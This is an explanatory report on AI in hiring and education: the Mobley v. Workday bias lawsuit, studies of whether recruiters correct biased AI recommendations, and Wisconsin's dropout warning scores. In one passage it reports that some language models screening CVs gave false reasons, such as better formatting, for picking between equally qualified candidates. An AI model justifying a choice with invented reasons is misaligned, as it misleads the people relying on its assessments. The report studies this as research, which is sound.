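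The age claim faces a separate risk on appeal. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts outside California have decided otherwise. In July she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but it could still come up on appeal after a judgment.

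### The dispute over who was scored

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike members of the age collective, class members generally do not have to opt in. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening system across its customers, and that a court can therefore decide for everyone at once whether the system disadvantages a group. They also say the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

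On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to decertify the age collective. It says that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If she decertifies the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims without prejudice, leaving them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

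The claim that employers decide is probably true in the sense that a recruiter or an employer's rule usually produces the final rejection. But the ICO found that a manager who clicks "reject" on a page of files marked red has not necessarily judged any of them, and experiments can test how far recruiters follow a score. Workday has a stronger argument when it says that employers differ. One recruiter may ignore the labels, while another reads only the applications labelled "strong". If agency depends on whether the employer actually handed over the screening, the answer could vary from job to job.

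Lin's 2025 order partly answers this. Whether the software gave older applicants worse labels does not depend on what recruiters did next. This reasoning works well for proving unequal scores but less well for proving that anyone lost an interview because of them, which I think is the weakest part of the case for a class.

Workday's second argument is that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who opted in. The sign-up process checked only which employers they had applied to, so it was bound to admit people without such evidence. The software may still have scored them. But the stricter stage exists to remove groups whose claims the evidence does not support, and the order put the burden on the plaintiffs.

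Workday also points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This point damages the plaintiffs most because it undercuts the inference that let the case proceed in 2024. If most of the employers that rejected these applicants had the features switched off, the rejections had an application form in common rather than the features. But the comparison does not show that the software was harmless. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the outcomes would look alike even if the features put older people at a disadvantage. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with and without the features.

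The plaintiffs say that applicants advance only if they get past the software's algorithms. Their most vivid evidence is the rejection that arrived in the middle of the night, which suggests that a program acted. But the program may have been applying a rule the employer wrote, such as a required qualification or a yes-or-no question about the right to work. Hughes says she was told in some rejections that she did not meet a job's minimum requirements when she did, but a badly set simple filter could also have caused that. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, the employer alone would be responsible for such a filter. The plaintiffs' claim is therefore strongest where employers switched on a scoring feature and used it to decide whose applications to read, and nobody has yet shown how many did.

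Workday, the defendant, says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the plaintiffs are missing part of what a disparate impact claim requires.

### Where the records are

A decision record for each application would make much of this dispute easier to settle. Parts of such records exist, but they are scattered and hard to obtain.

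Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features. It also hosts the applications, and it confirmed in 2025 that, with a customer's consent, it could find the label that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Without that consent, its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. Lin thought at the time that Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify people.

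A year later, the plaintiffs asked for the customers' applicant data and lost. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's ruling of 29 May 2026. She held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. But some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together. An applicant who wants to know how the software assessed them can therefore find that the vendor stores the data but has no right to it, and that the employer, which has the right, refers them back to the vendor.

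Age is a different problem, because employers may never have collected it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a substitute. This would work for Mobley's CV but not for CVs that leave the date off, and Workday says some plaintiffs sometimes omitted signs of their age.

Workday's own bias tests might show whether its tools disadvantage particular groups, without anyone tracing individual applications. Beeler ruled that the test data was privileged, because the company's lawyers had selected it and the purpose was to obtain legal advice. She also ruled that Workday had not waived the privilege by saying publicly that it tests its products rigorously. However, she ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that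 the results stay protected. This is sensible advice for a company expecting a lawsuit, but employers need those results to decide whether to switch on a feature, and anyone who has to explain a rejection to an applicant needs them too.

The court's orders contain little about whether recruiters looked at the labels or acted on them. The definition of the collective requires only that the result reached the employer. Without a record of what recruiters saw and did, even a complete set of scores would not show which rejections the software influenced.

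### Which parts of a pathway existed

Workday's customers had at least the beginnings of a use case. An employer had to choose to switch on a feature, and Candidate Skills Match has the defined task of comparing skills in a job posting with skills in an application. The orders and filings do not show a shared rule for using the result, so each employer was left to write its own. Workday told customers that its software could move candidates forward, and told the court that it did not recommend anyone.

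The orders don't describe a procedure for escalating applications to a person either. The labels "pending" and "unable to score" are obvious triggers for escalation, as is a rejection within an hour of a night-time application. Individual employers may have had such rules, but these have not been examined in the case because no employer is a defendant.

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If that is right, each employer should be able to name the person responsible for each rejection and explain it. The plaintiffs' subpoenas suggest that some employers could not or would not readily supply even the underlying data. Under Lin's agent theory, Workday would answer for its part, but only to applicants who find out that its software was involved. Boursorama reports that experts think many do not know, which may be why there have been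 so few lawsuits. To reach people who might have a claim, the court planned to have the plaintiffs pay for advertisements on social media.

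## Experiments on recruiters: does a human reviewer correct the AI?

Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, and most employers who spoke to the ICO said much the same about their hiring managers. How well this protects applicants depends on how often managers notice and reverse bad recommendations. Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Researchers have tested human review with online volunteers, HR professionals and working recruiters, and the results vary considerably.

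### A biased AI and a four-minute review

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed data from 528 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. In each of four screening rounds, participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth had a CV written for a different occupation. Eight of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

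To make the four qualified candidates equally good, the researchers had ChatGPT write work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the closest ratings for each job. Names and memberships, such as in an Asian student union, signalled race. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one nonwhite man or one white man and two nonwhite men, so the main outcome is how often white men were in the majority.

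No AI produced the recommendations on the screen. The researchers set them, so that they knew exactly how biased each set was. The first round had none, and another recommended one candidate from each group. In a "severe" round, the AI recommended only white men or only the others. In a "moderate" round, it favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) had done when the researchers used them to rank CVs. Some participants saw the same bias in reverse. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

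| What the AI recommended | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 49% |
| One from each group | 50% | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Mostly the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without AI recommendations, participants treated the groups equally. When the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Even when it recommended only white men, participants still favoured them nine times in ten, so Wilson was being generous when she told her university that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Participants resisted extreme bias a little more in the low-paid jobs, at 85% and 14%.

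A low opinion of the AI's recommendations did little to stop participants from following them. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Taking an implicit association test before screening helped somewhat. This timed sorting exercise measures how readily a person links, for example, white faces with high status. Participants who took it chose against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the main result, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing them less often for low-paid jobs, which weakens a stereotype but does not lead to more interviews.

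The main limit of the experiment is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI never gave the imaginary employer a worse hire. A participant with no other way to separate four similar CVs could sensibly use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment is therefore good evidence about close calls, where bias is also hardest to see in any single decision. It is poor evidence about whether people accept an obviously bad recommendation, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Participants picked him anyway in 15% of rounds. The researchers excluded those rounds, so the published figures come from the more careful ones.

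The participants were also not recruiters. About 39% reported a little experience in hiring or managing people, and experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis. But none of them had to work with the person they chose or explain the choice to a manager.

### Reviewing a list and searching beyond it

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, do face the consequences of their choices. For each vacancy, they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023 their software has begun each search with a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months to see how the recruiters and the software treated women and men.

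Their measure compares two shares:

ratio = (share of women with a CV online whom recruiters contact) / (share of men with a CV online whom recruiters contact).

If recruiters contact 8 in every 1,000 women and 10 in every 1,000 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity, and anything lower means women are under-represented. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a gap deserves attention, but Kaya and Bogers use it only as an illustration.

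| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone: its top picks, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching by hand, skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching by hand | 0.854 |

The figure for AI alone is hypothetical and assumes that, for each vacancy, the software contacted the same number of its own top candidates as the recruiter did. On the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list, the AI's top picks scored slightly better, at 0.710, and the recruiters' choices from the list raised this to 0.791. The recruiters therefore removed a little over a quarter of the AI's shortfall. They corrected much more than Wilson's participants did under moderate bias, but women were still worse off than in an ordinary search by hand.

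The searches that recruiters ran after looking at the list scored highest, at 0.876, and raised the combined figure. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone. They point out that the ratio rises with the attention a candidate gets. It is lowest among CVs that recruiters only saw in the results and highest among people they contacted. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so the recruiters could not easily have balanced their lists on purpose.

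The evidence for combining recruiters with AI is weaker than the evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's list. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the AI, often according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The AI's own picks were closer to parity on the vacancies where recruiters used it than on vacancies overall, so those vacancies were probably easier to fill evenly. This could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The ratio also counts every CV online, whatever the person's occupation, so a run of vacancies for electricians would lower it even if nobody was biased. Jobindex, where Kaya works, does not know who was eventually hired, so the figures do not show whether the fairer lists were also better.

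Even so, the study followed professionals filling real vacancies for more than two years, which no laboratory experiment can do. The Danish recruiters could also look for candidates outside the AI's list, whereas Wilson's participants had only five CVs and limited time.

### Who wrote the criteria

Both studies start once there are candidates to choose between, but generative AI, which writes text on request, may already have shaped the choice by then. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals for about an hour each between September and December 2025 and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire.

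The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say, and many described the AI as doing only minor tasks, but their accounts of those tasks suggest otherwise. They used AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the rubric for scoring interviews, and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect". A rubric is harder to overrule than a score when every candidate has already been judged by it and no alternative exists. Zeiser's Susan is in a similar position because she follows weights she never endorsed, but she knows that she is looking at a ranking.

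Many of the recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. Some had instructions from their superiors to use it, and others felt they needed it to keep up with applicants who used it to write their applications. They reported only small gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, particularly junior ones, were losing skills. This matters for oversight because a recruiter who has never written a job specification from scratch is less able to spot a poor one.

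Interviews can show where AI enters recruiters' work, but they are a poor way to measure what it changes. These interviews don't show how many candidates would have advanced under a different rubric. The researchers found most of their 22 participants by writing to 560 people. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and all of them described their own conduct from memory. People usually claim some control over their work when they talk about it, so it is unsurprising that the recruiters believed they had final authority. Their descriptions of what the AI did are more informative, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

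### Professionals who often overrode the AI

Recruiters who feel in control may regularly disagree with the software, but an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that this is not enough to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

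The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received money and decided how much to pay back. HR professionals and bankers then chose from 12 pairs of applicants, with the HR professionals deciding whom to hire for the adding task and the bankers deciding whom to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

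One group decided without help. A second got recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on theirs could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not affect how much participants followed the advice, and they followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report that they did not observe automation bias.

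Yet the discriminatory AI still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, though a nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead. A weak influence in one direction, repeated over thousands of choices, was enough to reverse the gender gap. An employer that cites its recruiters' many overrides as proof of human control could have the same problem, because the outcome depends on which recommendations they override. In this study, the overrides partly followed the professionals' own preferences for particular kinds of applicant.

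Most participants would also have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and those with AI help earned no more than those without it. But how well someone adds up numbers is much easier to predict from a form than how well they will do a job, so the experiment probably makes the AI look better, and the overrides worse, than they would in an office. Its strength is that the participants were experienced professionals, many of whom already used decision software at work.

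In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether its choices or theirs had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The interviews suggest this is partly because nobody had told the overseers what to look for.

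### When the AI interviews and a person decides

Other evidence suggests that human overrides can make hiring worse. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites 2017 research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that managers who overrode a job test's score hired people who left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have. Some of the strongest results in favour of AI come instead from software that gathers information about applicants and leaves the judgement to a recruiter.

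The largest such test is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026). According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), they worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covered 53,660 applicants, according to Zhao and Wei's review of research on AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

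Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, which professional recruiters had not predicted, according to the 2025 abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). In the later version that Zhao and Wei summarise, the numbers who started work and who stayed at least a month both rose by 18%. These percentages are based on everyone who applied. The equal rises mean that new hires from the AI group were about as likely to stay a month as those from the other group. The firm therefore found more acceptable workers in the same pool, and they were no less productive where the researchers could measure productivity. Jabarian and Henkel think this happened because the AI's interviews covered more of what mattered for the job and varied less than those by human interviewers.

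eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, and that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of them. The longer reviews may partly explain the gains, though the experiment did not test this.

This is strong evidence that an AI can conduct a good first interview for one kind of job in one country. It does not test whether people correct AI, because the AI collected the answers and the recruiters judged them. An employer could not cite it to support software that labels applicants "low" before anyone has spoken to them.

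Aka and colleagues come closer to a test of recommendations, since their recruiters saw an AI's ratings. They ran two experiments on the hiring platform of micro1, a company that sells AI interviews. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword-based CV score, or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed each finalist without knowing which group they came from. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

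The second experiment added the AI interview to a normal search for a junior software engineer, with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen passed from the group with AI interviews, compared with 12 from the group without. With so few finalists, this difference could be due to chance, although it is clearer after the researchers adjust for the candidates' characteristics. Passing an interview also doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Two of the four authors work for micro1. The researchers expect the largest benefit in junior technical roles, because CVs contain the least information about inexperienced people.

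The report helped because it contained information the CV did not. About 21% of the applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability. Recruiters typically didn't check the AI's ratings against the recording or transcript, but relying on them still led to better choices in this case because the ratings were usually right. An outside developer who read 60 transcripts agreed with 173 of the AI's 180 skill ratings and found the other seven too generous.

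The AI never assessed most of the people who lost out. Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the interview did not complete it. Recruiters were free to shortlist any of these 19,133 people but in practice ignored them. Women were slightly more likely than men to drop out. Applicants may be put off by the extra work more than by the AI. In the Philippines, where everyone had to do an interview of some kind, nearly four in five of those given the choice picked the AI. But in American technology jobs, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that requiring a recorded interview for an AI to assess cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, as Aka and colleagues summarise the result. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to leave, and recruiters cannot correct for that by reviewing completed interviews, however carefully.

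### Whether the AI can tell who is qualified

Relying on the AI's ratings worked for Aka's recruiters because the ratings were accurate. Many employers instead give CVs to a general-purpose language model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine such models could pick the better of two candidates.

It is rarely clear which of two real CVs is better, so the researchers generated pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. They listed the qualifications in 186 real job advertisements and, for each, generated a CV that met exactly the required ones. They then made a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing required ones. A competent screener should always choose the CV with more qualifications. The ranges below cover CVs generated by two different models.

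| Model | Better CV chosen, one qualification apart | Three apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The researchers allowed the models to decline to choose, and for the typical model 93% of errors were refusals of this kind. Across the software engineering jobs, GPT-5 chose the better candidate 94% of the time, declined to choose in 4% of cases and picked the worse candidate in about 2%. The small Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse one in about 14%. An employer can use a refusal as a trigger for passing the pair to a person. A system that must produce a ranking can't decline to choose, so an uncertain ordering looks the same as a confident one.

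The models were worse at recognising a tie. Given two equally qualified candidates, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose in 95% of the software engineering pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. Some models that did choose gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted much the same. A reviewer could catch this by reading both CVs, but a plausible reason makes that seem unnecessary.

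When the researchers made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to pick white men least often. But the models behind Wilson's experiment had favoured white candidates. A reviewer who has learned to watch for one of these biases could easily miss the other, and neither can be detected from a single choice between two good CVs.

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The larger, newer ones did better, so today's best systems probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the results are still useful to an employer that doesn't know which model its vendor uses. The test CVs were also tidier than real ones. On real CVs from an online forum, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average, mostly because they declined to choose more often. Real candidates also seldom differ by a single qualification. A recruiter may have to weigh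 a longer career against a more relevant one, and the study left out such comparisons because they have no clear right answer.

Testing a hiring tool only for bias can miss its inability to judge whether candidates suit the job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms with fictitious CVs, first varying race and gender and then submitting candidates whose experience did not match the job. Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. They treated groups alike because they barely differentiated between candidates. A recruiter would see a reasonable mixture of people on such a tool's shortlist, and would have to read the rejected CVs to find out that the tool had chosen almost at random.

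## Wisconsin's dropout warnings: scoring students and getting them help

About nine in ten students in Wisconsin's public schools finish high school in four years, one of the highest rates in the United States. The state also has one of the widest gaps between groups. In the 2019–20 school year, over 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. In 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated younger students' chances of graduating on time so that schools could help them early.

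A warning helps a student only if the school acts on it, so this section is mainly about what happens after the software flags someone.

### From school records to a red label

DEWS scored students in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15). It used the previous year's records of attendance, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools, and state exam results. These are the only four kinds of data listed in Wisconsin DPI's fact sheet for schools, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. But *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation that used DPI's own data and models, reports that the system had more than 40 inputs. They included race, gender and family income, as well as school characteristics such as size and the share of students who were not White. A counsellor who had read only the fact sheet would not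 have known that a student's race and income affected the score.

Every year, DPI trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew. Because those results take years to arrive, DPI trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16.

The score ran from 0 to 100. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with similar data had graduated on time. DPI then compared the score, plus or minus a margin of error, with a threshold of 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for most students, which gives the ranges in the last column.

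| Label | Rule | Usual score range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk (green) | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | Above 81.5 |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 78.5 falls within the margin | 75.5 to 81.5 |
| High risk (red) | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | Below 75.5 |

DPI set the threshold at 78.5 early in the programme because that put a suitable number of students in each group. About 11% of students were labelled high risk each year and 6% moderate risk. Schools could set a different threshold to suit local conditions and resources.

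At the start of each school year, DPI posted the scores on WISEdash, a website that school staff log in to. The main users were high school counsellors, who relied on the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. DPI advised schools to act immediately on high-risk students, then turn to the moderate ones, and to combine the score with current grades, attendance and behaviour. The fact sheet compares a warning to a car's "check engine" light, a sign that the driver should take a closer look. DPI also told schools that a student with no score might still be at risk, and that they should find out why the score was missing.

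The DEWS scores were advisory. In *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, Clune and Knowles (2016) reported that DPI could do little to make schools act on the scores beyond supplying them and offering training. They wrote that a policy like this often has just enough power to reach an administrator's desk. They also cited an unpublished study of how middle school principals used DEWS, which found that the link between its warnings and actual help was weaker than it could have been. Their assessment was candid, given that Knowles had a stake in the system, having published a paper on its design the year before.

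DEWS no longer produces scores for schools. Wisconsin DPI told district administrators that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 while it explored data tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. DPI still lists the data as unavailable on its DEWS web page and advises districts to use their own data to prevent dropouts. It offers simpler early warning tools on the same website, including a dashboard on absenteeism and Target Group Preview, which it released for the 2025–26 school year in October 2025.

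### How well the scores sorted students

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students who had DEWS scores in eighth grade and whose graduation results were known by 2021. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. The AUC, the usual summary measure, was 0.80. This means that 80% of the time, the score correctly ranks a random student who graduated on time against a random student who did not. Guessing would give 50%. An early paper on the system had predicted an AUC of 0.86.

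The same figures mean that most high-risk labels went to students who graduated on time. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,150 would get the label, and about 5,000 of those would graduate on time. About 1,600 others would be labeled low-risk but not graduate on time. DPI told schools that the system would identify more than six in ten of the students who would drop out or finish late. The evaluation's figures are roughly consistent with that if moderate-risk labels also count as warnings, but the high-risk label alone would identify only about half.

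Some of those 5,000 students may have graduated because a counsellor saw the label and helped them, which would make their warnings look like false positives in the data. Precision is therefore a harsher measure for student support than for fraud detection, where opening a file does not change whether the fraud took place. But the estimated effect of the help was small, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 5,000.

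The scores were also too low if read as percentage chances of graduating on time, and the error was larger for some groups than for others. About 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time, while non-White students who graduated at that rate had scores of about 60. This matters less for sorting students than for talking to them, since a counsellor who told a family that their child had a 35% chance would have been badly wrong.

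### False alarms and race

In April 2023 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published *False Alarm*, based partly on an internal DPI analysis from 2021. The analysis found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The Markup also reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. A DPI spokesperson replied that the analysis was not racist and that the maths reflected a racist society and education system.

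This seems to conflict with the evaluation, which found the scores more accurate for non-White students. Both findings can be true if the false alarm rate is the share of on-time graduates whom the system had flagged, which is the most likely definition given such a large gap. The invented example below uses groups of 1,000 students with roughly the graduation rates of Wisconsin's Black and White students.

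| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who will not graduate on time | 250 | 60 |
| Students flagged | 400 | 60 |
| Flagged students who do not graduate on time | 160 | 18 |
| Precision of the flag | 40% | 30% |
| Share of on-time graduates who were flagged | 32% | 4% |

Flags are more often correct for group A than for the comparison group. But a future graduate in group A is about seven times as likely to be flagged as one in the comparison group, because the system flags many more students in group A. DPI could narrow this gap by setting a stricter threshold for flagging group A students, but it would then miss more students who do drop out.

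Perdomo and colleagues point to a different unfairness. The system underestimated graduation chances most for White students, so a school that worked through its list in order of score would reach White students before equally at-risk non-White students. It would also reach students without disabilities before equally at-risk students with them, and better-off students before equally at-risk poorer ones.

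Which of these problems is bigger depends on what a label does to a student. If it brings tutoring, students ranked lower than they should be lose out. If it mainly makes teachers expect less, it harms students who were going to graduate anyway, and in Wisconsin those were disproportionately Black and Hispanic. DPI could have reduced the ranking problem by correcting the scores for each group, as Perdomo and colleagues recommend. Removing race from the inputs would probably have changed less than one might expect, because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that the school a student attends carries much of the same information.

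### Whether the label helped students graduate

It is hard to measure whether DEWS raised graduation rates, because students with high-risk labels were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues used the threshold to get around this. A student just below the line for a high-risk label is almost the same as one just above it, apart from the label. If the label brings help and the help works, there should be a jump in graduation rates at the line. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and what it estimates is

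effect = (graduation rate with a high-risk label) − (graduation rate with a moderate label), for students exactly at the line.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff, using only students within one point of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They included only students whose districts logged in to the system at least once a year.

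| Change of label | Students near the line | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An effect of nearly 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the range of plausible values includes zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimate is imprecise even though the dataset is huge, because fewer than 2,000 students were close enough to the cutoff to count.

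The method also cannot detect benefits for students far below the 78.5 threshold, who might have gained the most from attention. If counsellors looked at the scores, or if a school used its own threshold, students on either side of 78.5 would have got similar treatment, and the jump there would be small even if the system was useful. The researchers also tested whether the DEWS score helped to predict graduation beyond the data that went into it, and again could not rule out an effect of zero.

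Schools may not have done much with the labels. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and use was highest in poorer districts with lower graduation rates. But a district could download every score in one visit, so the login records don't show whether any student got a phone call, a tutor or a changed timetable.

### Why the school told almost as much as the student

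Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and a second only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes, average test scores and local incomes, so the second model gave every student in the same environment the same score. The researchers tested both models on about 40,000 students left out of the training data and looked at the 11% that each model rated most at risk.

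| The 11% rated most at risk | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores below the average | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model was better at finding students who would not graduate, but the researchers argue that this made no practical difference. If a form of help adds 5 points to the graduation chance of any student below 95%, it works in full for the students either method picks, because their chances are far below that. Helping 7,150 students would produce about 360 extra graduates whichever method chose them. The school-based method also needs less data about children and is easier to explain to parents.

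The reason is segregation by income and race. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts. Over 90% of students in those schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, and more than two-thirds are Black or Hispanic. Within a single school, the available data on individuals, such as test scores, did little to improve predictions of who would graduate. The researchers think the finding may hold in states like Minnesota or Illinois but warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

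The argument depends on help working equally well for everyone in either group, which nobody has tested. This is plausible for smaller classes or better facilities, which go to whole schools anyway. It is less plausible for a call home about absences, which is wasted on a student who attends every day. School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools. For about 10% of the test group, the individual model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-based model did not flag them. The researchers reply that these students attend schools with more staff time to spare. The case for using school-level data is therefore strong for deciding where the state sends money, but weaker for deciding which students a counsellor sees.

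### A seven-step procedure built on simple indicators

If finding at-risk students is fairly easy, the harder job is helping them, and another system put most of its effort there. The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) uses a few simple warning signs: poor attendance, suspensions, low grades and too few course credits. No model combines them into a probability. Staff follow a seven-step procedure, which Clune and Knowles describe in a version for middle schools:

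1. Set up a team with defined roles, regular meetings and the authority to act.
2. Load student data into a tracking tool.
3. Review the data for individual students and for patterns across the school.
4. Interpret it, asking teachers and parents what lies behind a warning sign.
5. Assign students to help, using a list of what the school offers and how much each student needs.
6. Monitor whether the help is working, and review it for students who are still off track.
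7. Evaluate the procedure at the end of the year, including the thresholds for flagging students.

DEWS covered roughly the first half of this list by supplying data and an interpretation of it, and left the fourth, fifth and sixth steps to each school. Clune and Knowles proposed that DPI join the two halves in a dashboard that already contained the DEWS data and had fields for recording which help each student got.

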